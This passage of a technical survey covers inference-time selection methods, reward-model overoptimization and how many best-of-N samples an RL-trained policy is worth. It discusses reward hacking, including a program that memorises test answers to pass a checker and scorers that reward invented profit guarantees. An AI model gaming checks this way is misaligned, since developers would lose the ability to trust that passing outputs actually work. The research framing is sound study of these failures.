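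The experiments mostly measured how closely VGB's outputs matched the target distribution. In the three-letter task with a trained value function, VGB had a lower KL divergence from the target than token-by-token guidance did, and its advantage grew with length. When a model with 500 million parameters wrote Python test cases, VGB's error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8, compared with 92.2 for token-by-token guidance. The two methods were about equally good at matching the types of object tested and at producing distinct test cases.

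Another test required English text without the letter "e". The value function checked the text so far and applied a fixed discount for each remaining token, so it needed no training. GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent than those from ordinary constrained decoding, which only blocks forbidden tokens and can leave the model stuck in an awkward phrase.

These benefits mostly required more computation, and the models and tasks were small. To save time, the researchers also stopped each walk at the first complete text, which the theorems don't cover. SMC can extend its drafts in parallel, so its running time grows in proportion to H, while VGB has to make its moves one after another. But SMC needs many drafts to correct the same errors. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) adapts VGB to continuous data and finds that verifier error slows the adapted version without changing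 its final distribution, whereas SMC with a limited number of drafts still produces a distorted distribution when the error is large.

### Resampling endings with QAlign

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, present QAlign, which needs no value function because it scores only complete replies. Like the method of Wang, Chen and colleagues, it repeatedly rewrites a reply's ending from a random point and sometimes accepts a lower score. QAlign starts from one ordinary reply instead of the best of four, and it accepts each new reply with probability

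e^(Δ/β) · (old length / new length)

or 1 if that is smaller, where Δ is the change in score.

The formula includes the length ratio because a longer reply has more places to cut, which makes any particular cut less likely. If β is 1 and a new reply of the same length scores one point lower, the system accepts it 37% of the time. The base model's probabilities cancel out of the formula, so QAlign works with any model that can continue a given text, even if its developer doesn't reveal the token probabilities.

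Like SMC and VGB, QAlign approaches the tilted distribution as computation grows, while best-of-N keeps moving toward the highest-scoring reply. This difference matters most when the scorer's very high scores are misleading.

QAlign produces a series of replies, so Faria and Smith return the most common answer or, for open-ended tasks, the reply most similar to the rest. With 1,024 replies per question from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, QAlign averaged 67.1% over five benchmarks, compared with 53.5% for best-of-1,024. Part of that gap comes from the voting, since a majority vote over ordinary samples scored 62.3%. A version of the model fine-tuned on preferences reached 65.6% with majority voting.

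### Searching for proofs and programs

Formal proofs are well suited to tree search because a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step exactly. In the usual procedure, as *VERITAS* (2026) describes it, a language model proposes a batch of tactics, commands that each carry out a step of the proof. Lean checks them, and the search algorithm updates its value estimates based on which ones passed.

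Lean can accept a correct tactic that doesn't lead to a complete proof, so the system needs a value function to decide where to search. This function is inexact, but the final check ensures that the system never returns an invalid proof. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) suggests training process reward models on the checker's feedback to help choose whether to keep, refine or restart an attempt.

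*VERITAS* also passes the checker's full messages to every stage of the search, instead of only a pass-or-fail result. In one attempt to prove Fermat's little theorem, Claude Haiku 5.5 cited a lemma that didn't exist. Lean's error message identified the bad name, and a retrieval component supplied a real lemma that completed the proof. With only a pass-or-fail result, the model would have had to find the mistake by trial and error.

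### Returning to an earlier state

All these methods assume that the system can return to an earlier point and continue from there. Rohatgi and colleagues express this as the assumption that one can sample the next token after any partial text. This is easy for drafts and partial proofs, because a program can copy, shorten or delete them. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) searches over both partial proofs and agents' contexts, the text an agent has accumulated while working.

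Agents that act in the world often can't meet this condition. Suppose an agent managing someone's savings sells a stock, emails the person's accountant and then gets a low score from the process verifier. Deleting those steps from its record doesn't reverse the sale or unsend the email. SMC with 32 drafts would need 32 copies of the account, and would have to duplicate some of them after each resampling. VGB would be even less practical, because a 50-step task could involve thousands of moves, about half of them reversals. Best-of-N has the same limitation, because each of its N attempts has to start from the same state.

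An agent can still search if the system can restore its environment, for example by resetting a virtual machine from a saved copy. Otherwise it has to search in a simulator, and the search may favor plans that exploit the simulator's mistakes. A system can also sample several proposals for the next action, score them as text, and carry out only the highest-scoring one. This doesn't require undoing any actions, but the scorer has to predict each action's consequences instead of observing them. Once the agent has acted, more sampling can't recover any options that the action removed.

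## Selection with an inaccurate scorer

The argument's fourth premise is that the scorer still measures what it should when selection is strong. This can be false even if the scorer is accurate on nearly everything the base model writes, because best-of-N returns the highest-scoring outputs, and the scorer's errors may be concentrated among them.

Suppose the true quality of replies to the savings question is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the scorer reports it exactly for 999 replies in 1,000. The remaining reply invents a guarantee of profit and is worth 0, but the scorer gives it 10. This scorer would do very well in ordinary testing, since it ranks 99.8% of random pairs of replies correctly.

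Best-of-N returns a flawed reply whenever the batch contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N. Otherwise it returns the best of N sound replies, whose average quality is 10N/(N+1). The average true quality is therefore

0.999^N × 10N/(N+1)

| N | Average score | Average true quality | Share of flawed replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.4% |
| 31 | 9.7 | 9.4 | 3.1% |
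| 256 | 10.0 | 7.7 | 23% |
| 1,024 | 10.0 | 3.6 | 64% |
| 4,096 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 98% |

The best N here is 31. If a fraction ε of replies is flawed in this way, quality peaks at about N = 1/√ε, long before the 1/ε samples needed on average to draw a flawed reply. At that peak, the best sound reply is already so good that more sampling can barely improve it, while the risk of drawing a flawed one keeps growing.

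### The gold reward model experiment

Measuring this effect with human judges is expensive because each curve needs many judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used best-of-N or RL to raise the proxy scores of a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model's replies, and recorded how the gold scores changed.

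The gold scores rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

RL: R(d) = d(a − b·ln d)

where R is the gain in gold score, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for RL. The best-of-N gain disappears entirely at d = a/b, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. If the peak came at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, the gain would disappear at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million samples. Overoptimization by best-of-N is therefore slow when measured in samples.

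Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to N = 60,000. The RL formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails when d is very small.

Larger reward models were more robust. For both best-of-N and RL, b fell smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. For best-of-N, a also changed smoothly with size, while for RL a single value of a fitted every size. More training data helped too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger base model, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from selection because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

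One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, with a gold score of 0.55. The method's main limitation is that the gold model is itself an inexact scorer, since it scored this answer above the correct one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves leave out any difference between the labels and what people want.

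### Why the true score falls

Random noise in the scores is not enough to explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if true quality and an independent error are both normally distributed, each extra point of score brings, on average,

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

points of true quality. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real. Selection is then less effective than it looks, but it never makes the output worse. They attribute the fall mostly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary replies that longer ones are better, and then give high scores to replies that are far too long.

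Later experiments found the same fall with weak scorers, but not always with strong ones. Huang and colleagues used best-of-8,192 to pick answers from Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K math problems. Accuracy was 5.6% lower than without selection when they used a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, and 13.1% higher when they used a 7-billion-parameter one.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that for best-of-N and similar methods, average true quality either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or turns exactly once. As stated, the theorem is too general. Suppose a reply is good if its score rank is in the bottom half or between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles, and bad otherwise. Then the share of good replies falls from 60% for single draws to 39% for best-of-3, rises to 95% for best-of-50, and falls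 to 37% for best-of-1,000. A single peak is guaranteed if true quality rises with the score up to some point and falls after it, as in the example with flawed replies. Developers who can't be sure that this condition holds should plot the whole curve instead of stopping at the first decline.

### The unavoidable cost of scoring errors

Huang and colleagues asked how well any selection method could do with an inexact scorer. They measure a method's regret, which is how far its average true reward falls below that of some better policy π*. The scorer's error, ε², is the average squared difference between its score and the true reward over replies from the base model π₀. They also use a version of coverage, C, which is the average of π*(y)/π₀(y) over replies y from π*. If π* always shows a behavior that the base model shows with probability p, and keeps the base model's relative probabilities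 among replies that show it, C is 1/p.

They prove that for every method that samples from the base model and scores the samples, there is some case in which

regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε²)

With the rewards in the savings example rescaled to run from 0 to 1, ε² is 0.001. The bound is then 0.08 for behavior that appears in one reply out of 100, and 0.24 for behavior that appears in one out of 900. This is a worst case, and a particular scorer may do much better. But rarer behavior requires a more accurate scorer as well as more samples, and extra computation can't make up for a lack of accuracy.

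Best-of-N can do worse than this bound. It can make any reply up to N times as likely, so the average squared error over selected replies can be up to N times ε², and the average error can be as large as √(N·ε²). In the savings example, that limit reaches 1, the full range of the reward, at N = 1,000. A small N avoids these errors but may miss the best replies. In the worst case, even the best choice of N leaves a regret on the order of ε^(2/3), while the ideal is on the order of ε. If ε is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

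Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, stops N from controlling both how widely the system searches and how far it trusts the scorer. It aims for the distribution

π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

where the developer chooses β, and λ is whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm has two stages:

1. Draw N replies, score them, and find the λ for which the average of max(0, (r − λ)/β) over the batch is 1.
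2. Go through a batch of replies, accept each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and return the first one accepted.

In the savings example, β = 0.2 on the original scale gives a λ of about 8. Replies that score 10 become about ten times as likely, those that score 9 about five times as likely, and those below 8 never appear. Flawed replies make up 1% of the output however large N is, and the average true quality stays at about 9.2. Huang and colleagues prove that with a suitable β, the method's regret matches their lower bound up to a constant factor.

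The experiments were less decisive. Huang and colleagues tested Phi-3-Mini with four reward models on each of three benchmarks, giving both methods a budget of 8,192 samples. InferenceTimePessimism had the higher average in 8 of the 12 combinations, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. On GSM8K, it gained 0.9% with the weakest scorer, where best-of-N lost 5.6%, but it did slightly worse than best-of-N with the strongest. The comparison also favored InferenceTimePessimism, since it used the best β while best-of-N used a fixed N. Huang and colleagues suggest that the gap was small because answers on these benchmarks are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal for such tasks.

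### Judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block reach a more favorable verdict on best-of-N because they measure both success and scoring error differently. Their measure of success is the win rate against the base model. Their measure of error, ε_pw, is the share of pairs of base-model replies that the scorer puts in the wrong order, with half weight when only one of the two rewards is tied. In the savings example, it is 0.2%. Up to a constant factor, best-of-N falls short of the win rate of a better policy π* by at most

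N · ε_pw · ln(1/ε_pw) + excess

The excess is the probability that π* gives to replies beyond N/ln(1/ε_pw) times their base probability. As N grows, the first term increases and the excess shrinks. The N that best balances the two gives the near-optimal win rate mentioned earlier.

This is consistent with the result of Huang and colleagues. Suppose one reply in 10,000 has a true reward of 1 and all the others have rewards between 0 and 0.01. A policy that returns a random reply from the top 1% has a win rate of 99.5% but an average reward of only 0.02. The proof that best-of-N is suboptimal relies on rare, high-reward replies like this one.

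Which result a developer should rely on depends on how much harm a mistake can do. For ordinary chat replies, win rate is a reasonable measure, because nobody has a meaningful numerical scale for quality and reward models learn from comparisons anyway. Win rate is a poor measure when some mistakes are disastrous, because a disastrous reply loses a comparison just as a worthless one does. In the savings example, if an invented guarantee were worth −1,000 points instead of 0, the best N would fall from 31 to 2, but the win rate at each N would stay the same.

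Even by win rate, best-of-N gets worse when N is too large. Sriraman and Block propose drawing N replies and returning one at random from the N/M with the highest scores, for a fixed M. As N grows, this approaches a random draw from the best 1/M of the base model's replies, so no reply becomes much more than M times as likely as it was under the base model. For large N, a developer could get the same result from ordinary best-of-N by capping scores at the cutoff for the top 1/M and breaking ties at random. The developer still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain more popular.

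### Other ways to limit selection

Soft best-of-N, which picks among the N replies with probabilities proportional to e^(r/β), also limits selection. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that if scores lie between 0 and R, its KL divergence from the base model is at most

ln [ N / (1 + (N − 1)·e^(−R/β)) ]

For large N, this levels off at R/β. Their analysis favors ordinary best-of-N when the scorer is exact and an intermediate β when it isn't. They tested this with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, with another language model as the judge. With a weak reward model, large N made the results worse, but less so with soft selection.

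The savings example allows a comparison of these methods when N is very large and each one makes the highest-scoring replies about ten times as likely:

| Method | Share of flawed replies | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, with no limit | 100% | 0 |
| Soft best-of-N, β = 1 | 1% | 8.9 |
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 0.2 | 1% | 9.2 |
| Random choice from the top tenth | 1% | 9.4 |

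The three limited methods return equally few flawed replies. They differ only in how often they return mediocre ones.

Each of these methods has a setting that determines how far to trust the scorer. HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, chooses it from a sample of replies for which the developer knows both the score and the true quality. For best-of-N, it looks for the N at which

∫₀¹ q(u) · (1 + N·ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

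where q(u) is the true quality of replies with score rank u. The left side is the rate at which average quality changes with N. The factor 1 + N·ln u is positive for roughly the top 1/N of replies and negative for the rest, so a larger N helps only while the top replies are sufficiently better than those below them. For soft best-of-N, the condition is that score rank and true quality are uncorrelated among the selected replies.

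In one test, Khalaf and colleagues used a scorer that was exact except in the top 5% of scores, where higher scores meant lower quality. From about 50 samples upward, soft best-of-N with a tuned β achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. They also trained small reward models on noisy labels and applied them to 800 prompts. Where the true reward peaked and then fell, tuning found a setting near the peak. Some of the scorers matched the true reward so poorly that selection didn't help at any N, so the best choice was not to select at all.

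Combining scorers can help if their errors differ. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) take a weighted sum of the scores of several reward models and the log-probabilities of several language models. They fit the weights, which can be negative, on 200 questions with known answers. In one test, they paired a vision-language model with an artificial scorer whose accuracy they could vary. When the scorer was right less than about 40% of the time, its fitted weight became negative, so a high score counted against an answer.

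On GSM8K, they combined four small language models. With Gemma-3-1B proposing answers, accuracy averaged 43.7% without selection, 59.4% with the best version of best-of-N, and 62.8% with the fitted combination. With Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four, best-of-N scored slightly higher than the fitted combination, at 84.5% against 84.3%. The fitted weights varied widely depending on which model proposed the answers.

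Shared errors limit how much combining scorers can improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues calculate this effect for scorers that choose between two answers and have normally distributed errors. If each scorer is right 69% of the time and their errors are independent, a combination of 16 is right 98% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, a combination of 16 is right only 75% of the time, and adding more scorers cannot raise this above 76%. Since reward models often inherit biases from the language models they are built on, combining several from one model family may improve accuracy little.

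### Errors with heavy tails

RLHF relies on a KL penalty to limit the effect of scoring errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso) proves that this penalty can fail completely if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

Suppose that scoring errors above t have probability 1/t², and that a policy raises the frequency of errors above one million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. This adds at least 10 points to the average score. But the policy leaves 99.999% of its output unchanged, so true quality is practically the same and the KL divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. By choosing larger and rarer errors, a policy can raise its average score without limit while its KL divergence shrinks toward zero. If errors above t had probability e^(−t) instead, raising the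 frequency of errors above one million to one in 100,000 would take about 10 nats.

When the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's true quality without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues find the same difference between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors, under slightly stronger assumptions, for a system that accepts any output scoring above a threshold. With heavy-tailed errors, raising the threshold eventually brings true quality back to the base model's average, because nearly every extreme score comes from a large error. The conclusion that independent noise only makes selection less effective therefore holds for normal errors but not for heavy-tailed ones.

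Best-of-N is safer than a KL limit in one respect, because it can make any output at most N times as likely. The policy in the example makes some outputs ten million times as likely, which would take best-of-N at least ten million samples. A limit on the increase for every output protects better than a limit on the average, but the protection weakens as N grows.

Current reward models don't seem to produce heavy-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B, an open reward model, and the scores were approximately normal. A search for token sequences with extreme scores also found nothing dangerous. The best sequence it found was so improbable that making the model produce it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. But the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and light-tailed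 scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. The favorable theorems also assume that errors are independent of true quality, which is probably false in practice.

### Errors in a new objective

When a developer swaps the scorer, the system selects the outputs that the new scorer rates highly, even when those ratings are wrong. The fourth premise therefore holds only up to a certain strength of selection, which differs for every combination of scorer and base model. To find that strength, the developer needs an independent measure of true quality, such as human ratings or known answers. Without one, the safest course is to keep N small, which also limits how far the system can move toward the new objective.

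Unusual objectives are likely to be the most difficult. If the base model rarely produces the desired behavior, a reward model trained on its replies will have seen few examples of that behavior and may judge it badly. The lower bound from Huang and colleagues shows that the reward model's accuracy matters most in these cases.

An exact checker has no scoring error, so drawing more samples never makes the result worse by the checker's own standard. But the checker may test the wrong property. Suppose a developer wants a fast sorting program and returns the fastest candidate that correctly sorts ten test lists. One candidate in 1,000 can't sort, but it recognizes the ten lists and returns stored answers, which is faster than sorting them. Best-of-1,024 then returns such a program 64% of the time, as often as the inexact scorer selected an invented guarantee, even though the checker's measurements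 were all correct. Generating new test lists for every candidate would prevent this particular failure, but the developer would have to anticipate it.

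## How many samples an RL-trained policy is worth

One way to compare best-of-N with RL is to find the smallest N at which best-of-N matches one sample from the RL-trained policy. Matching can mean either moving equally far from the base model or producing equally good outputs, and the N required can differ by many orders of magnitude between the two.

### Matching the KL divergence

The earlier figure of about 60,000 samples to match RL's 10 nats on summarization came from OpenAI's 2022 comparison of distances. OpenAI concluded that best-of-N suits only small amounts of optimization, and hoped that better reward models and RL methods would allow optimization well beyond 10 nats.

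The figure of 60,000 is best read as an upper limit. Best-of-N has nearly the highest win rate possible at a given KL divergence, so a policy 10 nats from the base model can win at most about as often as best-of-60,000, and it may win much less often. OpenAI similarly remarked that "not all nats are equal" after finding that best-of-N gained more per nat than RL did when the KL budget was small.

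Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, measured how much RL gets out of each nat. They started from the tilted distribution, which can be rearranged as r(y) = β ln [π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z. Averaging this over π*, averaging it again over π₀, and subtracting removes the constant:

average score under π* − average score under π₀ = β · [KL(π* ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π*)]

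In the earlier example, tilting with β = 1 raised the refusal rate from 10% to 23%. A refusal scored one point more than an answer, so the average score rose by 0.13. The two divergences were 0.07 and 0.06 nats. Both sides of the equation can be estimated from base-model samples alone, so the researchers could work out the highest average score available at each KL divergence without training anything.

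They compared this limit with best-of-N, for N up to 10,000, and with two standard RL algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The tasks were summarization with a 1-billion-parameter model and safety with a 7-billion-parameter model. Best-of-N stayed close to the limit throughout. Even after an extensive search for good training settings, RL gained only a fraction as much reward at every KL divergence tested. However, best-of-10,000 is at most 8.2 nats from the base model, so the comparison doesn't cover larger divergences. The reward model also provided the scores, so the results don't show which method people would prefer.

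### Nats that don't improve the result

RL can move a model far from the base model in KL divergence without improving its outputs. Suppose training teaches a model to open every reply with "Great question!", which the base model does once in a million replies. This adds 13.8 nats to the divergence even if the phrase doesn't affect the score. Best-of-N would need about a million samples to find such a reply, but it doesn't need one to get a high score.

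Length has a similar effect because KL divergence adds up over tokens, a standard result that *Sparse but Critical* (2026) explains. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token comes to 30 nats over 3,000 tokens. Best-of-N would need about 29 trillion samples to reach the same divergence, even if the longer reply had gained little.

Recent reasoning models show both effects. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compares RL-trained models with their base models token by token and finds that they diverge most at the start of a reply, with the divergence falling sharply afterward. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen3-4B-Base with an RL-trained version of it on 120 problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. The RL-trained version consistently opened with "Alright, I have this problem" and wrote 6,504 tokens on average,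 twice as many as the base model. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" recovered 35% of the RL-trained version's gain in accuracy.

We can use an experiment by Zhang and colleagues to calculate a minimum KL divergence from the base model for a policy that performs much like the RL-trained one. They built a hybrid that samples from the base model, except where the two models have different most probable next tokens. There it uses the RL-trained model's most probable token. This happens at about 4% of tokens, or roughly 249 times in an average reply of 6,217 tokens. Since a different token is most probable under the base model at each of these points, the base model gives the token used a probability of at most 50%, which adds at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the divergence. The hybrid is therefore at least 172 nats from the base model, and best-of-N would need more than 10⁷⁵ samples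 to match that.

With one attempt, the hybrid answers correctly 18.4% of the time and the RL-trained model 19.3%. The base model gets at least one correct answer on 30.0% of the problems in 16 attempts, so with a scorer that always recognizes a correct answer, fewer than 16 base-model samples would match the accuracy of either.

OpenAI's arithmetic is still right, but the comparison is of little use for understanding current RL. The limit of about 10 nats came from overoptimizing a reward model, and training on an exact verifier removes that limit. Reasoning models also write such long replies that modest changes per token can add up to hundreds of nats.

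### The exchange rate

Comparing results directly avoids the problem. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Salil Bhatnagar defines the exchange rate as the smallest N at which best-of-N from the base model is as accurate as one sample from the RL-trained model. The picker is the scorer that chooses among the samples.

A perfect picker returns a correct output whenever the batch contains one, so its accuracy is pass@N. If the base model succeeds on a prompt with probability p and the RL-trained model with probability q, matching the RL-trained model takes

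N = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up. If p is 40% and q is 70%, this comes to 2.4, so three samples are enough.

No real picker can do better than pass@N, because it can't return a correct output that isn't in the batch. The number of samples a perfect picker needs to match the RL-trained policy is therefore the minimum for any real picker.

With a picker that a developer could deploy, the base model may never match the RL-trained policy, however many samples it draws. Suppose the same base model is right 40% of the time, and the picker accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. If the system returns a random accepted output, its accuracy approaches 0.36/(0.36 + 0.18), or 67%, as N grows. It never reaches 70%, although a perfect picker would get there with three samples.

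### An image generator measured in samples

The most careful measurement of how many samples RL training is worth used image models, so its numbers may not carry over to text. Bhatnagar compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a public version trained by RL on GenEval, an automatic test of whether an image has the requested objects, counts, colors and positions. The 398 test prompts were new but followed GenEval's templates. An image counted as correct if two automatic judges, a vision-language model and an object detector, both accepted it. The practical picker was a different vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, which scored each image by the probability it assigned to "yes" when asked whether the image matched the prompt.

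| Method | Correct images |
|---|---|
| One base-model image | 41.2% |
| Best of 16 base-model images, practical picker | 58.8% |
| Best of 32 base-model images, practical picker | 60.3% |
| One RL image | 68.0% |
| Best of 16 base-model images, perfect picker | 75.6% |
| Best of 16 RL images, practical picker | 77.8% |

With a perfect picker, one RL image was worth about 8 samples (an exchange rate of 7.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.9 to 10.0). With the practical picker, best-of-16 scored 9.3 points below one RL image, and doubling the number of samples barely helped. The picker often missed a correct image in the batch. A second image model, FLUX.1-dev, gave similar results, with an exchange rate of 6.4 and a shortfall of 8.1 points.

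The size of the shortfall depended on who judged the images. In human evaluations, it was 5.5 points in one check and 6.5 in another. On the images from the first check, the detector's scores gave a shortfall of 10.8 points, while the vision-language judge's scores put best-of-16 ahead by 0.5. That judge accepted 35% of the wrong images that the picker had chosen but only 19% of the wrong RL images. This would be expected if the picker's mistakes tend to be ones that other vision-language models also miss. The detector erred in RL's favor, rejecting more of the correct base-model images than of the correct RL images. It resembled the reward used in RL training, which probably explains part of the difference.

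The average also combines two kinds of prompt with very different results. About a fifth of the prompts specified a position, such as one object to the left of another. A person who looked through eight base-model images for each of these prompts found a correct one only 52% of the time, whereas a single RL image was correct 92% of the time. On the other prompts, three base-model images were enough to match one RL image. The person saw the base-model images one after another, which may have made their judgments more generous, but the two kinds of prompt differed in the same way in every human check.

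An average also may not show that the base model hardly ever gets some prompts right. When each model had 128 tries at a prompt, the RL-trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model didn't, and the reverse was true for 3. Bhatnagar then gave the base model 1,024 tries at each of the 20, and it solved half of them. Most of the other ten combined a position with unusual colors, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza. Failing 1,024 times in a row suggests a success rate below about 0.3%, but the base model might still be able to draw the image.

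Generating one image takes 1.75 seconds on an A100 graphics processor, and best-of-16 takes 28.7 seconds, including the picker. Using one image from the RL-trained model instead of best-of-16 therefore saves about 27 seconds per prompt, which makes up for 1,000 processor-hours of RL training after about 134,000 prompts. The RL-trained model reportedly took about 2,000 processor-hours to train, so it would break even after about 267,000 prompts.

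A good practical picker can close the gap. In a separate test, the models had to draw images containing specified text, and the picker was a text-recognition program that checked each image against the requested text. With 5.6 samples, best-of-N matched a model trained by RL for this task, although only the vision-language model judged the results. The prompts in the main test may also have favored RL, since they used the same templates as the RL training.

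### Language models with a perfect picker

Language-model results also show exchange rates of a few samples. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports pass@k on math benchmarks before and after RL with GRPO. These figures give the exchange rate and the value of k at which the base model overtakes the RL-trained one when both draw k samples.

| Base model and benchmark | One base sample | One RL sample | Base samples needed to match it | Base model ahead by |
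|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AMC 2023 | 23.4% | 31.1% | 2 | k = 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 6.9% | 15.7% | 3 or 4 | k = 64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 40.7% | 53.3% | 3 or 4 | k = 8 |

The last column compares the RL-trained and base models at the same number of attempts. It indicates which model can solve more problems at all, whereas the exchange rate measures how much sampling RL saves.

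The best-known study of that question is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025). For math, they compared base and RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) on six benchmarks ranging from grade-school problems to AIME. They also tested models for programming and for math problems with pictures. The RL-trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva math benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model eventually solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that the RL-trained version solved.

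Yue and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent, but some of their results are closer to a tie. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six RL algorithms, without a KL penalty. At k = 256 on MATH-500, the base model solved 96.2% of the problems and the six RL-trained versions solved between 96.4% and 97.4%. On held-out problems from Omni-MATH, a harder collection, the base model solved 69.1% and the RL-trained versions between 67.0% and 69.7%. Longer training widened the base model's lead at k = 256. Between steps 150 and 450 of a GRPO run, pass@1 on the Omni-MATH problems rose from 25.1% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9%.

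If the picker is perfect, one RL sample is worth far fewer than 256 base-model samples here, whichever model leads at k = 256. On the Omni-MATH problems, the base model's pass@256 was about 40 points or more above the pass@1 of every RL-trained version.

A program that picks samples by comparing final answers can pick one whose reasoning is faulty but whose answer happens to be correct. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on problems that it rarely solved. They found at least one correct answer backed by sound reasoning on 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K and 5 of 6 from AIME. Lucky guesses therefore explain little of the result, though the AIME sample is very small.

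The more serious limitation is that this picker needs the correct answer in advance. Yue and colleagues chose pass@k over best-of-N to measure what a model can do, since best-of-N may miss a correct answer that the model has produced. The base model's lead at k = 256 is of little use on a new math problem without an answer key or a good verifier.

Formal proofs are an exception because anyone can run a proof checker, which will find a correct proof whenever the samples contain one. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) tested GRPO on theorem proving with up to 512 attempts. Training substantially improved the results for 1 to 16 attempts, but the improvement shrank with more attempts. A developer who can run hundreds of attempts per theorem would therefore gain much less from that training than one who can run only a few.

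Some of this shrinkage is inevitable because pass@k can't exceed 100%. If RL doubles a model's success rate on a problem from 10% to 20%, the RL-trained model leads the base model by 10 points at k = 1 but by only about 3 points at k = 32, where both almost always solve the problem at least once. A shrinking lead therefore doesn't show that RL added nothing. A result where the base model overtakes the RL-trained one is more informative.

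When the score has no such ceiling within reach, RL's advantage can last to much larger N. In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to write programs that draw pictures, using a reward for how well each picture matched its caption. They then used the same reward to pick the best of N pictures. Later checkpoints beat the one from step 30 of training at every N they tested. From the trend, they estimated that this lead would disappear at between a million and 100 million samples.

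They take this to mean that matching RL would require about a million candidates. But their comparison gives both checkpoints N samples, so the estimate doesn't measure how many samples from the earlier checkpoint would match one from the later checkpoint. Matching a single picture from the later checkpoint should take far fewer samples than matching its best picture out of a million. The estimate also relies on a very long extrapolation. Still, the result shows that the crossover Yue and colleagues found at tens or hundreds of samples is not a general property of RL.

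### Language models with a practical picker

*WebGPT* directly compares best-of-N sampling with RL, using an ordinary reward model to pick the answers. OpenAI first trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, to imitate people who answered questions by browsing the web. It then used the same reward model both to select the best of 64 answers and to train the model further with RL. Human judges preferred the best-of-64 answers to the imitation-trained model's ordinary answers 68% of the time, and preferred the RL-trained model's answers to the same baseline 58% of the time.

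So one RL sample was worth fewer than 64 base-model samples, even with an imperfect picker. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, preference rates of 68% and 58% correspond to gains of 0.75 and 0.32 points. If scores are normally distributed and human preference rises in proportion to the highest score in the batch, best-of-4 would gain about 0.33 points, so one RL sample would be worth roughly 4 base-model samples. This fits OpenAI's statement that best-of-4 already gave a significant boost.

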